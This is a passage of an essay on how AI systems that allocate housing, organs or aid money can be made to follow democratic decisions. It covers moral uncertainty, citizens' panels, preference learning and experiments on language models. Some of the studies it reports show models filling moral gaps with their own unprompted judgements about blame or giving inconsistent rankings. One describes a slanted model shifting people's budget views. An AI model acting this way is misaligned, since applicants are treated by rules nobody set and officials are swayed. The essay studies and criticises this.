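Instead of deferring, a developer could build the moral theory it thinks best into the system. One clear advantage is that a system with sound principles would refuse to help a majority deprive people, without waiting for a court. Defenders of this approach can add that deference is also a moral position, so the developer has to take one either way.

That is true, but deference is a position about who should decide. People who disagree about Marta and Peter can agree on that, but not on a theory that favours one of them over the other. Building a theory into the system would also mean taking sides in disputes that philosophers have not settled. A system built on Rakowski's version of luck egalitarianism might refuse Marta because she chose to care for her father, whereas one built on Anderson's democratic equality would not. If the developer switched theories,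 the next software update could reverse thousands of decisions without a vote.

### Hedging between theories

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that someone unsure which moral theory is right should treat that uncertainty rather like uncertainty about facts. Where the theories can be compared, the decision-maker gives each theory a probability, estimates how good each option would be if that theory were true, and chooses the option with the highest expected value.

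Suppose a system gives a 60 per cent probability to the view that need matters most and 40 per cent to the view that contribution does.

| Who gets the flat | Value if need matters most | Value if contribution matters most | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 10 | 2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
| Peter | 4 | 9 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 |

Marta gets the flat. But the two theories have no common unit, so it would be just as valid to double every number in the contribution column. Marta would then score 7.6 and Peter 9.6, and Peter would win even though nobody had become more confident in contribution. The calculation needs an exchange rate between the theories, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing the weight w in a weighted sum.

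Some philosophers avoid the sums by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, so they can give way on matters that are less important to their theory. This may help one person reach a sensible compromise, but residents don't elect the delegates, and the probabilities come from whoever set up the system. Hedging is more useful as advice to councillors who are unsure how to vote. It can also help them choose what should happen while a question is undecided. If one temporary arrangement would be a disaster on some plausible theory and another would be tolerable on all of them, the second is the safer choice.

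### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a third alternative in the 1990s for American health insurers, which had to limit treatment although nobody had elected them. They called it accountability for reasonableness. Like Waldron, they assumed that fair-minded people would go on disagreeing about priorities, so they set conditions for the process:

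- Publicity. The organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals. People can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Regulation. Somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

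Under the publicity condition, for example, Britain's transplant service would have to tell patients that its liver score counts only five years of survival, and why. A young patient could then argue on appeal that this cut-off works against her, and the service would have to respond to her argument. None of this would require a referendum on survival models, and doctors could still act quickly in an emergency.

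However, Daniels and Sabin's conditions don't give the public an equal say, and they may allow several incompatible rules. Fair-minded people disagree about whether a patient's drinking is relevant to a transplant when the risk of relapse is low. A committee could publish good reasons for either answer, hear appeals and still decide according to its members' own views. Daniels and Sabin hoped that publishing reasons would inform a wider democratic debate.

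Their approach therefore works better alongside democratic procedure than in place of it. A legislature can set the floor and the broad balance between need and desert, and leave a hospital or housing office to work out the details under the four conditions. If a detail turns out to shift that balance, the hospital or office should send it back to the legislature. The fourth condition also needs a regulator with legal powers, and in a democracy those powers come from elected representatives.

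## Getting a public decision into the system

Residents and politicians mostly argue in words, but software that ranks applicants needs numbers, cut-offs or an order of priority. If a council resolves to "put the neediest first but respect contribution", its housing office could still use most of the formulas available to it. There are four main ways to turn such a resolution into a formula.

| Route | Who decides | What they usually decide | How the result binds |
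|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Principles, minimum guarantees and sometimes exact figures | It is law, and courts can enforce it |
| Agency rule-making | A public body using powers from the legislature, normally after public comment | Detailed formulas and weights | It binds until the body changes it or a court finds that it exceeded its powers |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen to resemble the population | A choice between options, or recommendations | It usually only advises |
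| Rule learned from choices | The people who make the choices, and the designers who pick the questions and combine the answers | Weights | It binds only if a body with authority adopts it |

Legislation gives the firmest result. When the U.S. Congress wrote 80 hours a month and $580 into the Medicaid work requirement, it left programmers no room to pick other figures. But a legislature can't debate every weight in a score, so it often delegates the details to a public body. That body may then use one of the other routes to find out what people want.

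### A citizens' panel on pensions

In 2024 the South Korean parliament asked a panel of 500 citizens how to reform the national pension, whose fund was on course to run out in about 2050. Workers and employers together paid 9 per cent of wages. The replacement rate, the share of average past income that a pension replaces after 40 years of contributions, was falling towards 40 per cent.

A separate group, not the panel, had already narrowed the main question to two packages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *7 Public Agenda Items Derived Through a 2-Night 3-Day Workshop*. The same newspaper's *Pension Contribution Upper Age Limit Raised to 64 'Overwhelming'* reports the panel's answers.

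| Package | Contribution rate | Replacement rate | Support in the first survey | Support in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay more, receive more | 13% | 50% | 36.9% | 56.0% |
| Pay slightly more, receive the same | 12% | 40% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

The first package gained 19 points while the second lost only two, so most of the movement probably came from people who were undecided at the start. The totals can't rule out some switching in both directions.

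A higher replacement rate mainly rewards contribution. Kim Tae-il, a professor of public administration, told The Korea Times (2024) that it disproportionately favoured people who had paid in for long periods, such as 30 years. Peter would gain from it, but Marta would not, because five years of contributions are too few for even a reduced pension.

The panel dealt more directly with need when it considered the basic pension, which goes to the 70 per cent of older people with the lowest incomes. Of its members, 52.3 per cent supported keeping the current coverage, and 45.7 per cent wanted to cover fewer people and give more to the poorest. The difference was within the survey's margin of error, so the panel gave parliament no clear answer on this question.

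The panel's answer on the national pension was not binding either. The Asia Business Daily's *Regarding the Public Deliberation Committee's Investigation Results* reports that the opposition treated the result as settling what the state owed, while the ruling party complained that it left out the views of future generations. That is a serious objection to any panel on pensions, since some of the people who will pay have not been born.

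The parliamentary term ended without a law. In March 2025 the next parliament raised the contribution rate to 13 per cent in steps and the replacement rate to 43 per cent, according to the US Social Security Administration's *International Update* (2025). It adopted the full contribution increase that the panel's majority had backed, but only three of the ten percentage points the majority had backed adding to the replacement rate. It also expanded the pension credits for childbirth and military service, which broadens what counts as a contribution.

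It is hard to say how much the panel influenced them. Nobody had asked its members about 13 per cent and 43 per cent, so we don't know whether they would have accepted the compromise. If a city wants a panel's answer to set a weight, it needs to promise beforehand what it will do with the answer, and to offer options it is willing to carry out. The Asia Business Daily's *'Fiscal Burden from Rapid Aging'* reports that the Korean government was still discussing in 2026 whether to give poorer pensioners a larger basic pension.

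### Setting the weights for donated lungs

In the United States, federal law and regulations require the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules for sharing out donated organs, to consider medical urgency, avoid futile transplants and give patients fair access, but they don't set how much each aim should count. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller, 2021) describes how the network's lung committee turned these aims into one score out of 100. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every consideration, and the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. The patient with the highest score for a particular pair of lungs gets the first offer. Two sets of weights are shown below: those the committee proposed, which came into use in 2023, and those in force since May 2026.

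| Consideration | Proposed in 2021 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance and ease of transport | 10% | 15% |

To find out what people valued, the committee promoted an online exercise to patients, professionals and the interested public, and 196 people took part. They compared the considerations two at a time. If urgency and distance were the only considerations, and someone judged urgency three times as important, the method would give urgency a weight of 75 per cent and distance 25 per cent.

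Respondents mostly ranked transport low, apart from those who worked for the organisations that collect organs. By contrast, the old rules offered adult donors' lungs first to patients within a fixed radius, and an analysis found that this effectively gave distance 81 per cent of the weight and medical priority only 10 per cent.

The committee started from these answers and simulated the consequences. In the versions closest to the respondents' preferences, being under 18 had a weight of 31 per cent. Further analysis showed that children's chances of a transplant hardly improved once the weight passed 20 per cent, so the committee set it at 20 per cent. In the simulations, the weights it chose cut deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. Counting urgency twice as much as survival after the transplant cut deaths further, to 231, but the committee weighted the two equally because that gave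 the best overall survival, before and after surgery.

The points for past donors are the only part of the score that rewards something a patient did. At the proposed weights, having donated was worth five points, as much as 20 points on the urgency rating, which had a weight of 25 per cent. An official could explain that trade-off to the public in one sentence. Most respondents to the exercise had ranked donors low, but the committee kept this weight because people had said in feedback that donors deserved some recognition.

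The process left a record of what the 196 self-selected people preferred, where the committee departed from it and why, though it did not give them an equal say with everyone else. The next change left a weaker record. In November 2025 the OPTN board voted to raise the weight on transport from 10 to 15 per cent and shrink the others in proportion. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) had found that lungs were increasingly going to patients out of order, and the board hoped that shorter distances would help. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the new weights took effect by emergency action while the proposal went through the formal process.

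The board therefore voted first and took comments afterwards. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, says the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The foundation fears that more of the sickest patients will die waiting. The committee's 2021 simulations, which used slightly different weights, give a rough idea of the trade-off. Raising the weight on transport from 10 to 15 per cent cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles and raised deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269.

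The board had a reason to act, because published weights have little effect if many lungs bypass the ranking. But comments made after a change come too late to protect patients affected in the meantime. Commenters also objected that they had seen little evidence the new weights would solve the problem.

### Inferring weights from choices

People who can't name a weight can often say which of two applicants they would help, and a program can work backwards from such choices. Take the five households competing for two flats. Suppose a resident picks S (need 85, contribution 30) over R (need 50, contribution 90). S is 35 points ahead on need and 60 behind on contribution, so if the resident is using a weighted sum,

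35w > 60(1 − w), which means w > 0.63

She then picks Q (need 70, contribution 60) over S, which implies

30(1 − w) > 15w, which means w < 0.67

Two choices have narrowed her weight on need to between 0.63 and 0.67. Real people are less tidy. If she also picked P (need 90, contribution 10) over Q, that would imply a weight above 0.71, and no single number would fit all three answers. Learning programs therefore usually treat each choice as a matter of probability:

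chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

where d = a × (A's need − B's need) + b × (A's contribution − B's contribution)

The program finds the values of a and b that make the person's actual answers most likely. The weight on need is then a ÷ (a + b). For example, if a = 0.06 and b = 0.04, the weight is 0.6 and the predicted chance of choosing S over R is 43 per cent. Under the model, people's choices are uncertain in close cases like this one and nearly certain in lopsided ones.

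WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, applied this approach to a real allocation problem. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has to decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive each donation of food. The system worked as follows:

1. Donors, volunteers, staff and people from recipient organisations chose between pairs of possible recipients.
2. A program learned a separate set of weights for each participant. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and keep whichever version represented them better.
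3. When a donation came in, each participant's model ranked all the organisations.
4. The system gave each organisation points according to its place in every ranking, added them up and recommended those with the most points to the charity's dispatcher.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses the data, lists eight factors the models used, including travel time, local poverty and income, and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food. None of them measures desert, so the participants were weighing need against convenience and against spreading donations around.

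*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which set out the voting method behind the project, reports that many participants answered as many as 100 questions and that their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. But the data reused in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cover only 19 people, with 45 choices each. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the most weight to the charity's staff. That may suit a charity, but a city that gave its housing officers extra votes would have to defend that choice to everyone else.

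Rachel Freedman and colleagues added blame to a similar exercise on kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. Members of the public chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and general health, and the researchers used these choices to score each type of patient. A healthy 30-year-old who had rarely drunk alcohol scored 1, and one who had drunk heavily scored about 0.1. The matching program first found the plans that gave the most transplants and used the scores only to choose between them, so the public's preferences could not reduce the number of people who got a kidney.

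Using a learned weight only to break ties between plans is a careful way to limit its effect. But in a tie, a judgement about drinking can still determine who gets a kidney, even though triage rules mostly exclude drinking as a factor. The data also don't record why people made that judgement.

### What the choices leave out

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, choose between pairs of kidney patients and give their reasons. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

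Many of the interviewees reasoned roughly as the models assume, treating some facts as more important than others, and several added up points. But they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much, and half of them used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, when they thought dialysis became dangerous. One treated a patient with one dependant the same as a patient with two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations".

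Suppose someone gives ten points to any patient with dependants. A program trained on her choices between patients with no dependants and patients with two may learn to award five points for each dependant. It will then wrongly predict that she would favour a patient with four over a patient with one. A more flexible model could learn the threshold, but officials and patients would find it harder to understand.

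Past behaviour poses a deeper problem for measuring desert. Some interviewees counted drinking or smoking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, others because the patient had ignored warnings. The first reason concerns expected benefit and the second concerns blame, but both lead people to pick the non-drinker, so a model fitted only to their choices cannot distinguish the two. A survey could separate them by stating that the patient's drinking will not affect the transplant. Respondents who care only about the outcome should then stop counting it against the patient.

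The designers also decide which facts people see. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reuses kidney data in which each respondent made about 400 choices between patients described by five facts, including weekly working hours. Most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees thought working hours should not count, because they were medically irrelevant or would make access to a kidney depend on productivity. A program can still infer a small weight for working hours from the choices, and somebody then has to decide whether to keep it.

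Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds while explaining themselves, and six were unsure of their answers. A program would probably treat such changes as random error, even when the later answer was the more considered one. The interviews may exaggerate the problem, since the researchers deliberately chose two comparisons that people in an earlier study had often answered differently on different days. Twenty people are also too few to show how common these habits are. Still, the study suggests, as a precaution, letting participants discuss cases and see the rule inferred from their answers before anyone adopts it.

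Most of the interviewees thought AI could help with kidney decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

### Democratic AI

A program can also invent a rule and adjust it until people vote for it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this at DeepMind with an online game for groups of four (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule then shared it out.

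Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The three standard rules in the experiment would divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

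To build the AI's rule, the researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A second program then tested redistribution rules on the imitation players and used their votes to learn which rules were popular. Finally, new groups of real people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted in a last round that earned them more money. The researchers added these games to the training data and repeated the process.

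The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, where the poorer players had only 2 coins, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 63.3 per cent of the votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

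The winning rule broadly followed the liberal egalitarian one, rewarding players for the share of their coins they gave. The main difference was that players who put in less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. The researchers also trained a version on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, that version paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who were the majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and even the poorer players ended up worse off.

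The players in the game had no needs, such as rent or medical care, so the experiment tested contribution against equality, and we cannot infer from the votes how people would weigh either against need. Every player could also afford to put in half their coins, so it is reasonable to treat a low contribution as a choice. A welfare scheme that copied the penalty would cut off people like Marta, whose low contributions have another explanation. Koster and colleagues warned that the method could favour majorities over minorities. They presented it as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would still have to implement.

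In 2025 members of the team published a related experiment in *Nature Communications*. An AI planner shared out a common resource that shrank if players kept too much for themselves. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players. This rule did about as well as the planner and was more popular, which is encouraging for a public body that has to publish its rules.

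### AI-assisted deliberation

AI can also help people discuss what the rule should be. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system in *Science*, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting procedure selects one. The members criticise the selected statement, and the system revises it.

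More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the tests. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and discussion left the groups less divided. A city could use something similar to find out what residents agree on before it asks them about numbers. But drafts chosen for wide approval may leave out whatever people disagree about. Supporters of Marta and supporters of Peter could both endorse a statement that housing should "help those in need while recognising contribution" without settling how much weight the software should give to each.

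*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process in which a committee of citizens chooses which projects to fund from a shared budget. The committee first defines the areas the projects should affect, and these become settings in an algorithm. The algorithm builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project when its supporters can jointly pay for it, so a minority can usually fund something. In housing, a comparable committee could define what counts as contribution, including whether unpaid care does, and leave the calculation to an algorithm.

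### Counting the votes

Even if every resident names a weight for need, somebody has to combine the answers into one rule. Suppose 100 residents vote on how much need should count for the five households. Forty-five want a weight of 0.8, 20 want 0.6 and 35 want 0.5.

| Counting rule | Result | Who gets the two flats |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular weight | 0.8 | P and S |
| Median weight | 0.6 | Q and R |
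| Mean weight | 0.655 | Q and S |
| Each voter backs the two households that his or her weight selects | R gets 55 votes, P and S 45 each, T 35 and Q 20 | R, and either P or S |

The voters and their opinions are the same in every row. S gets a flat under two of the rules, misses out under the median and ties for the last place under the fourth. Q, who has the fewest supporters in the final row, wins under the median and the mean. WeBuildAI's method, which gives points for each place in a ranking, would also choose Q and R.

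The most popular weight, 0.8, is hard to defend in this case because 55 of the 100 residents want need to count for less. The median, 0.6, has the advantage that no majority wants to move it in either direction, since only 45 residents would raise it and only 35 would lower it.

The mean reflects how far apart people are, but people can move it in their favour by exaggerating. If the 35 residents who want 0.5 claim to want zero, the mean falls from 0.655 to 0.48, and the flats go to R and T, as those residents hoped. The median stays at 0.6.

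The median works less well when there are several weights to set, as for lungs. The medians of the separate weights may not add up to 100 per cent, and hardly anyone may support the resulting package. A single weight can also leave a large minority on the losing side month after month. To address this, *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) looks for a ranking rule that is proportional over a whole series of decisions. A council could instead reserve a share of the flats for each principle. It should choose a method before it sees the votes, because afterwards each side can work out which way of counting would let it win.

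## Instructing a language model that handles cases

Once a council has voted for a formula, the housing office can rank applicants whose need and contributions it can score. But a language model that reads the letters and drafts the decisions will often face questions the council never voted on, and experiments show that it does not handle them neutrally.

### Dividing money without a rule

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 language models share out money when nobody tells them who should get it. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, guided by about 1.3 million real GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns. Changing the applicant's name and the cause of the hardship produced 600 requests. In the main task, a model divided $10,000 among two to five of these requests "based on funding priority".

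One applicant is two months behind on rent after losing work for lack of a car. Lukk gave this story five versions:

- the applicant does not explain what happened to the car;
- an accident wrecked it;
- the applicant ignored engine trouble until it broke down;
- the applicant wrecked it and was caught driving drunk;
- the same, but the applicant has since started counselling.

The rent arrears are identical in all five. The table gives the average gaps across all the stories. The last column compares each gap with what an applicant would get from an equal split of the money.

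| What differed between the applicants | Gap | Share of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| External cause or the applicant's own choice | $469 | 23% |
| Own choice or a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | $691 | 35% |
| Stigmatised cause, with or without steps to put it right | $795 | 40% |
| Race, in requests that told different stories | $121 | 5% |
| Race, in otherwise identical requests | $36 | 1% |
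| Gender, in requests that told different stories | $102 | 2% |
| Gender, in otherwise identical requests | $25 | 0.5% |

Applicants with an external cause received $1,160 more on average than those with a stigmatised cause and the same need. Applicants who were putting things right received $795 extra on average, but this figure is less typical because one model, Grok 4.20, gave them $3,508 extra. Without Grok 4.20, the average would be roughly $590.

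When requests differed only in a name that suggested the applicant's race, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. When they differed only in the cause of the hardship, it gave equal amounts in 3 per cent of cases. The models had evidently learned to ignore race when the comparison was obvious, but they treated blame as a good reason to pay less. The public also considers blame, since control over the problem is one of the five deservingness criteria. Lukk didn't ask people to judge the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models were harsher than a human panel would have been. The largest models followed the pattern more closely than the smallest, so a more powerful model would not necessarily be more neutral.

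Naming a principle widened the gaps. Lukk added a few words to the instruction on some of the requests and recorded the median gap across models. These medians are lower than the averages in the first table because they come from a different set of comparisons.

| Words added to "funding priority" | External cause or own choice | With or without steps to put it right |
|---|---|---|
| None | $165 | $100 |
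| "who would benefit most from receiving the funds" | $280 | $433 |
| "who is most deserving of support" | $381 | $467 |

Unsurprisingly, the word "deserving" increased the penalty for blame, but so did the other phrase, which describes expected benefit. The models may have predicted that people at fault would make worse use of the money, or the phrase may have prompted a stricter judgement of them. Either way, a city that wanted a model to ignore blame could not achieve this by telling it to help whoever would benefit most.

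Models also tend to favour some areas over others when dividing a whole budget. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, whereas European countries spend about 40 to 45 per cent of their social budgets on them. Part of the difference arises because the twelve areas included education and the environment, which the real figures leave out. Even so, the models gave housing about four times its actual share. Pensions are largely entitlements that people have paid for, and a government could not cut them by two-thirds without breaking its own rules.

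### One kidney and two patients

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite attitude to blame. Hosseini and her colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a "reasoning" mode in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations. In each case, two patients needed the only available kidney. Patient B had damaged his health by drinking, taking drugs or smoking, and Patient A had not. B had since stopped, his doctor did not expect a relapse, and both patients had the same prospects. The model could choose A, choose B or decide randomly.

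Lok Chan and colleagues had already put these cases to 445 people recruited online. The people chose Patient A 67.6 per cent of the time, Patient B 3.2 per cent, and a random decision in the rest. Reasoning models chose A 9.4 per cent of the time, and non-reasoning models 24.7 per cent. Most model configurations chose a random decision in nearly every case, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose B, which people rarely picked, about a fifth of the time.

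The models did hold Patient B responsible for his habit. When asked about this in a related set of cases, they and the human participants both averaged about 4.4 out of 5. But the models agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.9 for the human participants.

The models were also more affected than people were by what B could have known. When B knew the risk to his kidneys, 71 per cent of people chose A, compared with 62 per cent when neither he nor his neighbours could easily have known. The models' figure fell from 24.2 to 7.5 per cent.

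Neither the models nor the public is the obvious standard for a hospital. Transplant rules mostly leave blame out, so the models came closer to medical practice than the public did. But if a hospital's rules did count past drinking, after a proper public decision, a model might not apply them, with no indication that it hadn't, unless its instructions were explicit.

### Why blame mattered in one study and not the other

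The two studies used mostly different models, but that can't fully explain their different results, because both tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Without its reasoning mode, it gave less money to applicants who were at fault in one study and chose randomly in every kidney case in the other, so something about the task must have changed its answers.

| Possible explanation | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
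|---|---|---|
| The models reasoned before answering | Yes, in the kidney study | The same models decided randomly 88.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.5% without |
| Earlier questions in the conversation affected the answer | Yes, in the kidney study | Random decisions fell from 83% to 64% when each question came alone |
| The kidney question offered a random choice | Only the wording | Between 74% and 79% chose it under three wordings, and 59% when it became "decline to choose" |
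| Both kidney patients had equal prospects | Only indirectly | Models chose the non-smoker for a hip replacement slightly more often, but the difference could be chance |
| Money can be divided and a kidney can't | No | – |

Reasoning and the earlier questions seem too weak to explain the contrast, since most models still decided randomly without them. The random option seems a more plausible explanation, but the models dividing money could also have avoided favoring anyone by splitting it equally, as they did when only race differed. Nobody has repeated the kidney test without the random option.

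Divisibility may matter because a model can give someone a few hundred dollars less without leaving them with nothing. But when Lukk's models had to rank five requests instead of dividing money, each step up in blame still lowered an applicant by about one place. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* also gives reason to doubt this explanation, because doctors seemed to find responsibility more relevant in detailed cases where treating one patient meant not treating the other. If models resembled those doctors, blame should have counted for more when there was only one kidney to allocate.

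Equal prospects look like the best explanation. When an applicant for rent money has lost a job through drinking, a model may expect the same thing to happen again. In the kidney cases, the patients had equal prospects and differed only in blame. In the hip cases, smoking made complications after surgery more likely, which gave models a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker. Two configurations switched heavily towards the non-smoker, but most did not.

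*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, supports this explanation. Models chose between patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependants. Nothing in the cases made the patients' prospects equal. The models mostly chose lighter drinkers and hardly ever chose a coin toss when it was offered. Rewording that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models decide readily when there is an accepted reason and draw lots when only culpability separates the patients. That is plausible, but the earlier study used older models, so the comparison isn't a clean test. A clean test would give the same models the same cases and change only the sentence about prospects.

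The practical difficulty for a city is that small changes, such as adding a doctor's prognosis to the file or offering a "no preference" button, might affect how heavily blame counts.

### The same files in a different order

A model may also give different answers to the same question. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave two models the real questionnaire answers of homeless households in St. Louis. Each model saw two households at a time and picked one for longer-term housing. The researchers used a statistical method to turn its choices on about 40 per cent of the possible pairs into a complete ranking, then repeated the whole process. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings for each group.

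| Households | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

For young people, DeepSeek's second ranking was almost unrelated to its first. Correlations with the two official scores that St. Louis had used ran from −0.20 to 0.22, and most were close to zero or negative. These low correlations prove little by themselves, because one of the scores came from the VI-SPDAT, which predicts harm poorly. The disagreement between runs is a more serious problem, because an applicant's place in the queue would depend on when the office ran the model.

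These models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers used them because the files were confidential and had to stay on the researchers' own computers. They also tested eight other models, most of them larger, on ten pairs of households from public data. Those models usually gave the same answer when asked about a pair again, but they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others.

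When shown only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models mostly gave the longer-term housing to the household at lower risk. An office that let the model choose the principle for allocating housing could therefore have done the opposite of federal policy, which is to put the most vulnerable first.

The same team returned to the problem with three newer models. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked at homelessness services and emergency departments and separated two kinds of consistency. One concerns choices that go round in a circle, as when a model prefers Marta to Peter, Peter to Lucy and Lucy to Marta. The other concerns whether two runs agree:

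consistency within a run = 1 − (circles found ÷ most circles possible)

agreement between runs = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Five households form ten pairs and at most five circles. A model that produced one circle would score 0.8 for consistency. If two runs put eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, their agreement would be 0.6.

Llama always had the best consistency within a run and Qwen the best agreement between runs, so an office that checked only one of these measures could choose a model that did badly on the other. The office can compute both from its own files before launch, without knowing the correct ranking. But Pokharel and colleagues warn that neither measure detects a consistent bias. A model that put every heavy drinker last, in the same order each time, would score perfectly on both.

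### What to put in the instructions

If the argument for deferring to a democratic decision is right, the model should not fill a moral gap by itself, whether it would do so harshly or kindly. A city could give it five instructions:

1. Apply the rules in force, including the council's answers to earlier questions. Use only the facts that those rules make relevant.
2. If a rule has more than one reasonable reading and the choice would change the result, quote the words that cause the problem.
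3. Set out each reading and what the applicant would get under it. Do not recommend one.
4. Send the question to the named official, and follow the council's temporary arrangement until an answer arrives.
5. Record the rule, the facts and the documents behind each step.

The limit on facts matters even if the model only writes summaries. A summary that opens with "dismissed for drinking" directs the reader's attention to blame. The model could instead list the facts in the order of the clauses they relate to, and leave out the cause of the hardship if no clause mentions it. The instructions should also define words such as "priority" and "deserving", since Lukk's results show how much a few undefined words can change.

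The office can't rely on the model to detect every gap. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on nearly 4,000 human decisions about kidneys to try to make them choose a coin toss where people were undecided. The models did begin to choose it, but more than 60 per cent of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided. So the office should list the gaps it already knows about. It can then plant others in invented applications and check whether the model reports them.

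Asking for several readings without a recommendation protects the official's judgement. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a public budget before and after talking to a model. Those who talked to a politically slanted model moved towards its slant, even when it went against their own politics. A caseworker could be swayed in the same way if one reading is worded warmly and the other coldly. The office might alternate which reading comes first and have someone from each side of the dispute check the standard wording.

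A model's recorded reasons make its decision easier to understand, but they don't prove what caused it. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five configurations, sorting the texts with a fairly crude keyword search. In cases where the model rated Patient B highly responsible and still decided randomly, 97 per cent of the texts acknowledged his responsibility and then appealed to fairness. An official reviewing a benefit decision needs reasons that are easier to check. If the record cites clause 3 and a bank statement, anyone can read both and see whether the result follows.

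### A hardship payment

Suppose a city runs a hardship fund for tenants. It pays up to £800 of rent arrears if the applicant has less than £500 in savings and faces eviction within 28 days. The arrears must also result from "circumstances beyond the applicant's control".

Owen is 36 and owes £760. He has £90 in the bank and will lose his flat in 16 days. He lost his warehouse job for missing shifts because of his drinking. He started treatment five weeks ago and encloses a doctor's letter with a diagnosis of alcohol dependence.

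A model with no further instructions might well pay him because he is in treatment and refuse another drinker who isn't. That would match the pattern in Lukk's experiment, but the fund's rules don't mention treatment. Under the five instructions, the model would write a note like this instead:

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Conditions met | Arrears of £760 (landlord's statement), savings of £90 (bank statement), eviction in 16 days (court notice) |
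| Gap | The rules do not say whether losing a job through alcohol dependence is "beyond the applicant's control" |
| Narrow reading | Owen missed the shifts and his employer dismissed him for it. He gets nothing. |
| Wide reading | Dependence is an illness that reduced his control over his attendance. He gets £760. |
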